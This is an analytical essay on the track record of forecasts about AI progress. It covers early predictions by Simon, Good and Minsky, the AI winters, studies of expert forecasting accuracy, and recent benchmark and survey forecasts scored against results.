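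The best data on exaggeration come from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. About a third of the relevant releases overstated the evidence that one thing caused another. When a release did this, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. Much of the exaggeration in the news therefore seems to start at universities, although the study could not prove that the releases caused it. Exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage, so universities may gain less from exaggerating than they expect.

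Brooks thinks that when AI researchers claim to have shown one instance of learning or planning, the words "one instance" get lost before the result reaches the headlines. Salem Press' *Seasons of AI* reprints a 2019 essay by Sebastian Schuchmann, who cites an analysis in which media articles about AI became 1.5 times more positive between 2016 and 2018. The tone shifted especially in early 2016, when AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo may have caused the shift, but the timing alone doesn't establish that, and an article can be enthusiastic without forecasting human-level AI.

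Even accurate reporting can create a false impression that experts have changed their minds. Suppose one researcher in 20 always expects human-level AI within five years. A reporter who calls 20 researchers at random after a breakthrough has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of reaching at least one who expects this. A five-year forecast also makes a better headline than a 40-year one. Readers would therefore often see short forecasts after breakthroughs, even if no researcher had changed their forecast.

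People who expect rapid progress in AI have more reason to enter the field, so its researchers aren't a random sample either. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed people in 2012 and 2013, asking when there would be an even chance that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers. The gap is consistent with self-selection, but only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers replied, and people who attend AGI conferences may also know things that others don't.

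Short forecasts would probably be common even if nobody profited from them. If incentives were the main cause, people should be bolder in public than in private, but Anthropic's risk report gave a lower estimate of AI's effect on research in its public version than in its private one. The heads of AI companies, who have the most to gain from optimism, were only slightly too optimistic in Todd's comparison. Metaculus users mostly have no laboratory to fund, yet their median date for "general AI" moved two and a half years earlier between October 2025 and October 2026. Incentives can still affect these users indirectly, because they read the same announcements as everyone else.

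### When a result is good evidence

A new result should bring a forecast of human-level AI forward if it removes a doubt that had made the forecast later. How far the forecast should move depends on how surprising the result would have been if human-level AI were still far off. Research on neural networks includes one result that removed such a doubt and another that did not.

As Mitchell describes, the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s did well on fairly simple examples but could not scale up to complex problems, so it was reasonable to expect computer vision to stay poor. In 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify a thousand kinds of objects in photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. It had learned from more than a million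 photographs, so the doubt about scale no longer held. Within three years, newer networks had beaten the 5.1% error rate of one trained human. A forecaster who responded in 2012 by predicting good image recognition much sooner was right to do so. There was less reason to predict human-level AI sooner, because that forecast also depended on doubts about language, reasoning and much else.

The perceptron had also removed a doubt. Rosenblatt claimed that his training procedure would eventually teach a perceptron any distinction it was capable of making. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher and one of Rosenblatt's fiercest critics, told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that he hadn't believed this at first. The claim turned out to be mathematically correct, and Minsky admired it. He then began to worry about which distinctions a perceptron could not make.

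A very small network shows the problem. Suppose it has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and responds when ux + vy is greater than a threshold t. Training can change u, v and t. The network should respond when exactly one input is on:

- to respond to x alone, it needs u > t;
- to respond to y alone, it needs v > t;
- to stay silent when both are off, it needs t ≥ 0.

Adding the first two conditions gives u + v > 2t, and 2t is at least t because t is not negative. The network will therefore wrongly respond when both inputs are on. Training cannot fix this, because no values of u, v and t meet all the conditions. Rosenblatt's layer of randomly connected units could solve this small case, but in 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons faced much more serious limits on larger tasks, such as telling whether a figure is all in one piece.

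Rosenblatt's proof was good evidence that perceptrons could learn, but no evidence that they could represent what human-level AI would need to know. Anyone who moved a forecast of human-level AI much earlier because of the proof was mistaken, because it was still doubtful that perceptrons could represent that knowledge.

The same reasoning applies to GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who expected human-level AI to take decades because AI couldn't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game had good reason to change that forecast in September 2026, but someone who mainly doubted AI's judgement in long, open-ended work had much less. Stating their main doubts before a result arrives helps forecasters, because afterwards it is easy to believe that AI has just gained the one ability it still needed to reach human level.

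### Why the same result prompts dismissal

A result that leads some people to expect human-level AI soon often leads others to decide that the task never required intelligence. After Deep Blue won, anyone who had believed that only a generally intelligent system could become chess champion had to accept that the machine was generally intelligent or give up that belief. Most gave up the belief. Researchers use the term "AI effect" for this habit of deciding that a task doesn't require intelligence once a machine can do it. John Morton of Bell Laboratories predicted something similar in the perceptron's era, when he said that anyone who insisted that future machines couldn't think would have to redefine thought.

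Redefining intelligence can be reasonable. Schuchmann notes that researchers once thought solving chess would explain intelligence, largely because people find chess so hard. Deep Blue showed that a computer could play superb chess without the other abilities that usually come with it in people. Chess was therefore a poor test of intelligence, and it made sense to stop using it as one.

The redefinition is harder to defend if a critic picks each new requirement only because machines still fail it. One test is whether the critic named the requirement in advance and has kept to it. Marcus's central demand, that AI must perform reliably on unfamiliar problems, does well on this test because he first made it in 1998. His lists of specific tasks have done worse because AI can now do several of them. A critic who kept replacing those tasks with new ones would never have to admit that AI had improved.

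Dismissal can also serve people's interests, as it did with the perceptron. Rosenblatt's rivals in the 1960s wanted to program computers with explicit rules and symbols, and they competed with neural network researchers for military funding. When Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman edited the leading collection of AI papers in 1963, they left out neural networks and called progress on them "barely discernible". Papert later admitted that "some hostility" lay behind his work with Minsky, partly because they thought neural networks were wasting money and effort. Their proofs were correct but applied only to networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. Many researchers took the proofs as evidence against all neural networks, and research on multilayer networks, which underlie today's AI, attracted little support until the 1980s.

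## Predictions from the 1950s to the 2000s, and what became of them

The neglect of neural networks was part of a wider disappointment. In the 1950s and 1960s, several founders of AI predicted that machines would match people within a few decades, and no such machine appeared. Sceptics often hold these failures against present forecasts. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) takes past over-optimism as a sign that the people who know a field best may be too excited by its advances to see how hard the rest will be, though not as proof that today's optimism is wrong. The strength of this argument depends on how many separate predictions failed, and on whether the people who made them held views typical of their field.

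### The famous predictions

Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell helped write one of the first programs that could prove theorems in logic. In a November 1957 talk, published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon predicted that four things would happen within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good made his best-known forecast in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), an IBM lecture partly about Rosenblatt's newly invented perceptron. Marvin Minsky made his in 1967, two years before he and Papert published their proofs about perceptrons. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many such forecasts to their original wording in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

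| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be "the world's chess champion" | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Critics will accept a computer's music as having "considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | No agreed test |
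| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about such programs | 1967 | Missed |
| Good, 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" will take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | In 20 years, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation", the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | About the 1990s | Missed |

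Chess took 40 years instead of the ten Simon predicted. The theorem prediction is harder to date because people disagree about which theorems are important and whether the computer must also think of the theorem itself. On a strict reading, the prediction may not have come true until OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. The music prediction was loose enough that it might already have come true when Simon made it. He mentioned in the same talk that a computer at the University of Illinois was composing music, and that a competent judge had found the result aesthetically interesting.

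People who repeat Good's 1959 forecast usually leave out its range and its condition. He gave a range of about 13 to 30 years, and his 20-year estimate for a useful brain applied only if someone built such a machine in the next 100 years, which he thought more likely than not. The range was far too narrow, and it didn't improve when he revised it. In 1970 he predicted an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, for about 1994, give or take ten years. That was 24 years away, compared with the 20 years he had given for the useful brain 11 years earlier.

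Simon wrote his line about "any work that a man can do" in 1960, though people usually date it to 1965, when he reused it in *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965). Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon says in the same passage that people will keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in the jobs they do relatively best even if machines can do every job. Read literally, Simon's line about "any work" was a forecast of human-level AI, and it failed.

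Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that the same essay's picture of work in 1985 held up remarkably well. Simon expected machines to take over simple, repetitive sequences and people to keep work that needed flexible problem-solving, or the use of senses, hands and legs in unpredictable surroundings. He misjudged what machines would be able to do in 1980 but was largely right about how work would be divided between people and machines.

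The most extreme forecast of the period may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter, Brad Darrach, was careless at best. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the moon for months without help. Minsky later said his real view had been closer to a remark by his colleague John McCarthy, that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to 400 years. Muehlhauser could not find a version of that remark from before 1977, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was.

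### What other researchers expected

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was at least as eminent as Simon or Minsky and much less optimistic. In 1961 he said that pattern recognition and translation might require a new type of computer, in which large groups of components work together and no single component has an easily described job, which is a fair description of a neural network. Two years later he wrote that he expected little that was spectacular from brain-like networks for a decade or two. He thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". But he did expect remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from programs that used rules of thumb, the approach Simon favoured.

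John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, was more sceptical still, although he admitted that he wasn't an expert on computers. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told him that his general picture of computing was almost completely false. Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, the machine on which Rosenblatt had simulated the perceptron, could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce was an outsider, but his reply suggests that the optimism of two of the field's leaders was not the only reasonable view at the time.

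The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took a middle position in 1960. He cited an Air Force study group that thought machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until about 1980. He expected people and computers to work in partnership until then, with people setting the goals and judging the results while computers did the routine work. The study group's date was too early, but Licklider had allowed for that by writing that the partnership might last ten years or 500. His division of labour is close to how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents today.

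The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. They said when they expected computers with the intelligence of an adult human:

- 27% expected them within 20 years;
- 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years;
- 42% expected them to take more than 50 years.

Only about a quarter of these researchers shared Simon's optimism. By 2022 the dates predicted by the first two groups, 59% of respondents, had passed, so most had predicted too early a date, though many were off by a moderate amount. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* puts the median answer at 50 years, longer than in most modern surveys. The median is rough because the form apparently offered no choices between 20 and 50 years.

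Muehlhauser points out that the vast majority of early AI papers don't say how long human-level AI would take. Researchers who expected it soon had more reason to publish a date than those who expected a long wait. A list of famous predictions therefore makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

### The two downturns

AI research lost support twice, in episodes known as "AI winters". The first roughly fits the claim that the field keeps promising human-level AI and failing to deliver it, but the second mostly does not, though people often cite both as proof.

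By the early 1970s the founders of AI had promised machines that could solve problems of any kind, and sponsors had also paid for automatic translation. Researchers had delivered programs that worked well on carefully simplified problems. This success was little evidence that the methods would work on larger problems, where they often failed because of the combinatorial explosion. A program with ten options at every step needs to consider 1,000 sequences to find a three-step solution, but a trillion to find a 12-step one.

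Funders lost patience at different times. In 1966 an advisory committee told the US government that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine and that nobody was likely to soon, and the government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for the British government, which then ended its support at all but two universities. At about the same time, the American military's research agency, DARPA, cut its AI spending because a new law required it to fund projects with a military purpose. The cuts hurt basic research most. The AI historian Nils Nilsson even calls 1975 to 1985 a boom time for the field, because money for practical applications kept coming.

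Much of that money went to expert systems. To build one, programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down the specialists' knowledge as rules, such as "if the order includes this disk drive, add that cable". The computer manufacturer DEC used an expert system called R1 to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

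In 1981, Japan's government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the AI funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. The Japanese project built computers that could carry out many steps of logical reasoning at once, but not the planned machines that would converse with people and understand pictures. Companies found that expert systems were expensive to keep up to date and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. When the market shrank in the late 1980s, the makers of specialised AI computers were hit hardest, since ordinary computers had become cheap and fast enough to do the same work.

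Salespeople exaggerated. *Machinery of the Mind*, a book about the field in those years, quotes a 1984 brochure in which a software company announced that AI had "finally come of age". But few people were forecasting human-level AI. Muehlhauser reports that a search for published predictions found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all of which extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Senior researchers, openly worried about the excitement, introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn of what would follow if expectations rose too high. Because so few people had forecast human-level AI, the crash a few years later is weak evidence about such forecasts, though it is good evidence that investors can overpay for useful but limited technology.

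### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always 20 years away. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this using 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to one year. He used the middle of any range, the year for which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the answer of the median expert in a group. When someone predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. This makes the forecasts comparable but can distort them. For example, "within 100 years" may become a date 50 years earlier than "in about 100 years", although the two forecasters may mean much the same thing.

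Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI, since the two groups' predictions looked nearly identical. They also found little support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

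The comparison between experts and others turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. The figure of 62 matched a column that recorded whether people relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good and three others appeared on both sides because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. Brad Darrach, the *Life* reporter, was in the expert group. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction, blamed a misunderstanding between the authors, and noted that Grace could find the error only because they had published their data.

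Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small but clearly differ. People who worked on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to put it 10 to 25 years away, and outsiders were the most pessimistic. The study is therefore no longer evidence that experts and laypeople make the same predictions, though it doesn't show which group was right.

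The tendency to predict dates about 20 years ahead remains after the correction, though its meaning is less clear than the joke implies. Armstrong and Sotala found the same pattern among 15 predictions that had already failed, and took this as a sign that newer predictions shared the old ones' biases. But no one can tell a correct forecast of AI in 20 years from a failed one until the 20 years are up. The data also cannot show that people kept predicting the same distance decade after decade, because most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, according to the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts.

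AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeated statements by the same person from the collection, which left 65 predictions. All six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the median of 30 years. If each were equally likely to fall above or below the median, all six would fall below it only about 1.6% of the time, so the early forecasters were probably unusually optimistic. Predictions from before and after 2000 otherwise looked much alike.

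People who volunteer a public prediction also tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer a survey, by about a decade in AI Impacts' comparison. AI Impacts guessed in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that selecting people who were already optimistic about AI could bring median dates forward by about another two decades. These are rough estimates from few forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions known by 2018, including survey answers, so the 95 that Armstrong and Sotala analysed were a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

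The pattern of predicting AI in about 20 years has since partly broken down. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still expected AGI in 24 years, assuming it comes this century, but Metaculus users expected "general AI" in about four.

### How much the record should change present views

After reading several histories and many of the original predictions, Muehlhauser concluded that optimism about human-level AI peaked once, between 1956 and 1973. He had started with the common view that AI has been overhyped repeatedly and that today's forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic. Most researchers had become cautious by the mid-1970s, and the excitement of the 1980s was about something narrower than human-level AI.

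He also found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in the cleaned collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He took this as a reason not to draw strong conclusions from patterns in the data.

If he is right, the early failures count for less than the same number of independent failures would. Simon, Minsky and McCarthy knew one another and shared some assumptions. Several of the first AI researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. When that turned out to be false, their forecasts failed together, which is closer to one failure than to several. The missed deadlines still show how badly brilliant specialists can misjudge their own subject.

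Muehlhauser asked whether he would have done better. He thought that with less than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus's report. He had expected the report to be poor but found its criticisms of the methods then in use largely correct. He admitted that he couldn't know, since he read it already knowing what had happened.

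### The hype cycle

Many people describe AI's booms and winters with the hype cycle, a model from the technology research company Gartner that plots expectations over time. A breakthrough sets off publicity, and expectations climb to a peak that the technology cannot justify. They then fall into what Gartner calls the trough of disillusionment. Some companies keep working on the technology and find out what it is good for, after which expectations recover to a realistic level. Gartner publishes charts every year that place dozens of technologies along this curve.

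The curve shows what people expect of a technology, not what it can do, and it has no fixed timescale. A forecaster who believes that AI is at the peak of the curve therefore can't use it to tell when the trough will come, how deep it will be, or whether progress will slow at all.

Studies of Gartner's own charts give little support to the idea that technologies usually follow the hype cycle. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports instead of regular cycles. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed the charts from 2000 to 2016 in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). More than 200 technologies had appeared on them, over 50 for only a single year, and he found just a handful that moved along the curve even roughly as expected. This is an imperfect test, because technologies can also disappear from a chart when Gartner renames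 or merges them. But much of the model's appeal comes from famous cases such as the internet, which boomed, crashed and recovered, and people rarely talk about the technologies that never recovered or never crashed.

AI fits the curve only loosely. Expectations have risen and fallen more than once, each time for different methods. Today's language models came from neural networks, which most of the field had abandoned, not from a revival of expert systems.

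### What carries over to the present

The first-step fallacy misled the early forecasters and is still common. Neither this fallacy nor the bias towards early dates in public statements depends on the technology.

AI funding is more secure than it was in 1973, when the field depended on a few government agencies and one critical report could end research at most British universities. OpenAI and Anthropic alone now have revenue of about $100 billion a year, and no single sponsor could stop the work. But AI companies also had paying customers in the 1980s, and DEC's savings were real. Paying customers can sustain a company only if sales grow as fast as investors expect, and AI companies now spend so much that they need very large sales.

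The products themselves differ more. In 1957, Simon warned his audience that there were still very few examples of programs that solved problems by rules of thumb. Expert systems worked, but each handled a narrow task and needed rules written by hand. A single language model now writes software, translates and solves hard maths problems. One of the main reasons early forecasts failed was that forecasters were extrapolating from almost nothing. That is no longer the case, though the uncertainty about judgement and unfamiliar problems remains.

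The largest change is in computing power. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, so we cannot tell from the failures of the 1960s what the researchers' ideas would have achieved on adequate machines. The founders' mistake was partly about hardware. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that a 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Present forecasters have far better machines and far more data about what extra computing power achieves, but they still have to guess how much is enough for human-level AI, and whether computing power is what is missing. Shannon warned in 1963 that even with ten billion artificial neurons, nobody would know how to connect them.

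## Forecasts made since 2012, scored against events

Forecasts made since 2012 are easier to score than Simon's or Minsky's, because many forecasters gave probabilities, set deadlines of a few years or less, and agreed in advance how to judge the outcome. They mostly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks and in mathematics, and overestimated its effect on jobs and its progress in driving. People who think AI is overrated and people who think it is underrated can therefore both cite many failed forecasts.

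### Test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting site Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics contests, and the best system at the time solved 6.9% of them.

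| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The forecasters overestimated performance only on the altered images.

The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because of luck. The system that scored 50.3% came out on the day of the deadline. A day earlier the record was still about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the forecasters clearly underestimated progress, since they hadn't expected a score above 50% until June 2025.

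The forecasters may have missed partly because the average payout was only about $20 a question and the site limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Even for 2026, Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3%.

Forecasts for the next year were more accurate. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the MATH record reached 69.6% by June 2023, slightly below the middle of his own published forecast, and that the MMLU record was slightly above the middle of his forecast for that benchmark. Metaculus users were about as accurate as he was. Hypermind's forecasters were close on MATH but again far too low on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had worked out that combining two existing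 methods should already give about 74%. Some of the underestimation therefore came from not looking closely at what AI could already do.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about dangers to humanity, including AI, and had them try to change one another's minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 questions that have answers so far. Four of them show how much probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

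| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' average was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%. Both groups underestimated progress, but better language models were behind all four results, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

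A general pessimism about new technology doesn't explain why the superforecasters and experts underrated AI, because both groups were too optimistic about two other technologies. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were even more optimistic on both.

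Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. The formula had an advantage because many questions were about things that change slowly.

One group of forecasters came much closer on benchmarks. Epoch AI scored predictions about 2025 from 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest. Besides their nearly exact median on FrontierMath, they forecast a best score of 1.1 on RE-Bench, against an actual 1.13. A score of 1 on that test matches a solution by human experts. Their forecasts were too low for cybersecurity problems (62% against an actual 82%) and simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%).

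Epoch doubted that faulty questions had held the SWE-bench score down, partly because models had together solved 87% of the problems. But OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 16% of the test's problems. A score of 88% may have been impossible without memorizing some answers, so this miss is weak evidence of whether the forecasters overrated AI.

These respondents took rapid progress unusually seriously, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But they were a sizeable group, and their benchmark forecasts were about right, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI.

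### Todd's comparison against the panel's own reports

Todd bases much of his case on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, of which he is a member. The panel's reports support him on the direction of the errors but differ on some details.

The largest gap between forecast and result was on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd says AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

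The gap between 33% and 53% may amount to three problems. A reader commenting under the institute's post points out that the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% means about two problems, and Todd's 53% would mean eight, though he may have used a different set, since the problems change over time. The leading models before GPT-5.2 had solved one problem each, and three between them. The experts were too pessimistic, but saying that GPT-5.2 reached their 2030 score five years early makes a difference of about three problems sound more dramatic than it is.

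Todd also says that most people expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that AI got there in April. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey this spring, the general public's median was three hours, while experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos at three hours and six minutes. In less than three weeks, the record had made over 80% of the gain that experts expected in eight months. It hadn't yet passed the experts' forecast, though Todd's summary implies it had.

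His ranking of the forecasters also needs qualifying. Superforecasters were clearly more pessimistic than AI experts in the 2022 tournament, but this spring they were more optimistic than the experts about time horizons. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

Todd calls the heads of AI companies only a little too optimistic, because what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. This is lenient, since an error of up to a year is small in absolute terms but can triple the predicted wait. If their longer forecasts are off by the same factor, something they expect in five years could take 15.

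Todd has a stake in the answer. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. If almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress, the article looks better than its critics claimed. He is open about his own misses, but in most of them he was too cautious, which is easy for him to admit because it supports his main argument. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the range he gave, and the other two were much too low.

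The institute's reports, which don't depend on Todd's grading, still support his main point. The institute concluded that recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. The benchmark evidence for Todd's claim is therefore good, as long as "almost everyone" allows for the AI Digest respondents as exceptions.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, and 352 of them answered. The research organisation Rethink Priorities scored the answers in February 2023 and judged that AI had reached ten of the milestones. The researchers' forecasts had implied about nine by then.

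Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long (0.26) or two-thirds as long (0.29), so they seem to have judged the overall pace well. Alexander reached a similar verdict in *Through a Glass Darkly*, finding six forecasts too early and six too late.

But a score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.22 that someone would have got by giving every milestone the same 28% chance, the share that AI reached (nine of 32). The researchers were roughly right about how many milestones AI would reach but much less accurate about which ones. AI reached four of the eight milestones they gave at least an even chance, and six of the 24 they thought less likely. Writing and coding improved faster than they expected, while robotics and game playing improved more slowly.

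The scoring also depends on judgement calls. Rethink Priorities' first score was 0.19. It rose to 0.21 after Alexander questioned some of the verdicts and the Rethink Priorities author changed two, on StarCraft and on explaining a machine's moves in a game. Alexander counted the high-school history essay as a success for AI, but Rethink Priorities did not because it had found no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that earned high marks.

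In summer 2022 Grace repeated the survey with the same wording. This time Alexander found nine milestones that AI reached earlier than the researchers expected and none that it reached later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. They even predicted future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached. For example, a poker program had beaten champions in 2019, but the median respondent expected that in 2027.

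Trick questions can't explain all of this. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents judge how hard a task sounds and choose a matching delay instead of forecasting a date: about three years for easy tasks, five to ten for medium ones and about 50 for hard ones, regardless of when they are asked. This would have worked in 2016, when the median respondent expected good high-school essays in 2023, which Alexander graded as exactly right. It would have failed in 2022, when the technology was almost finished but the median had moved back to 2025. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had always named the same delay, and not at all if they had kept to the same date.

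The success in 2016 may therefore have been partly luck. Only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered the 2016 survey, so the results don't show that the same people got worse, but they make it hard to treat the 2016 success as evidence of lasting skill.

The largest apparent miss was in mathematics. In 2016 the median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of the top journals was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. According to Todd, in another survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

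If the proof is right, that median was about 28 years too late. But nobody has formally validated the proof, and Todd says doing so could take several years, so the forecast can't be scored yet. OpenAI has also claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems, which Todd counts as solved. Those claims make it less likely that AI's ability in research mathematics is an illusion, but they come from the same company as the proof.

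The institute's panel came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Substantial help is a lower bar than a solution, so the comparison with 2054 is rough. Even the panel would have been surprised to see a solution in 2026.

### Products and jobs

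Predictions about products and jobs have usually erred in the other direction. These are some of the best known:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will "do better than radiologists" | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Not in the job as a whole |
| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of driverless cars in ride services, without steering wheels | 2021 | Missed |
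| Elon Musk, 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI is "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed on most readings |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | No sign of it across the industry |

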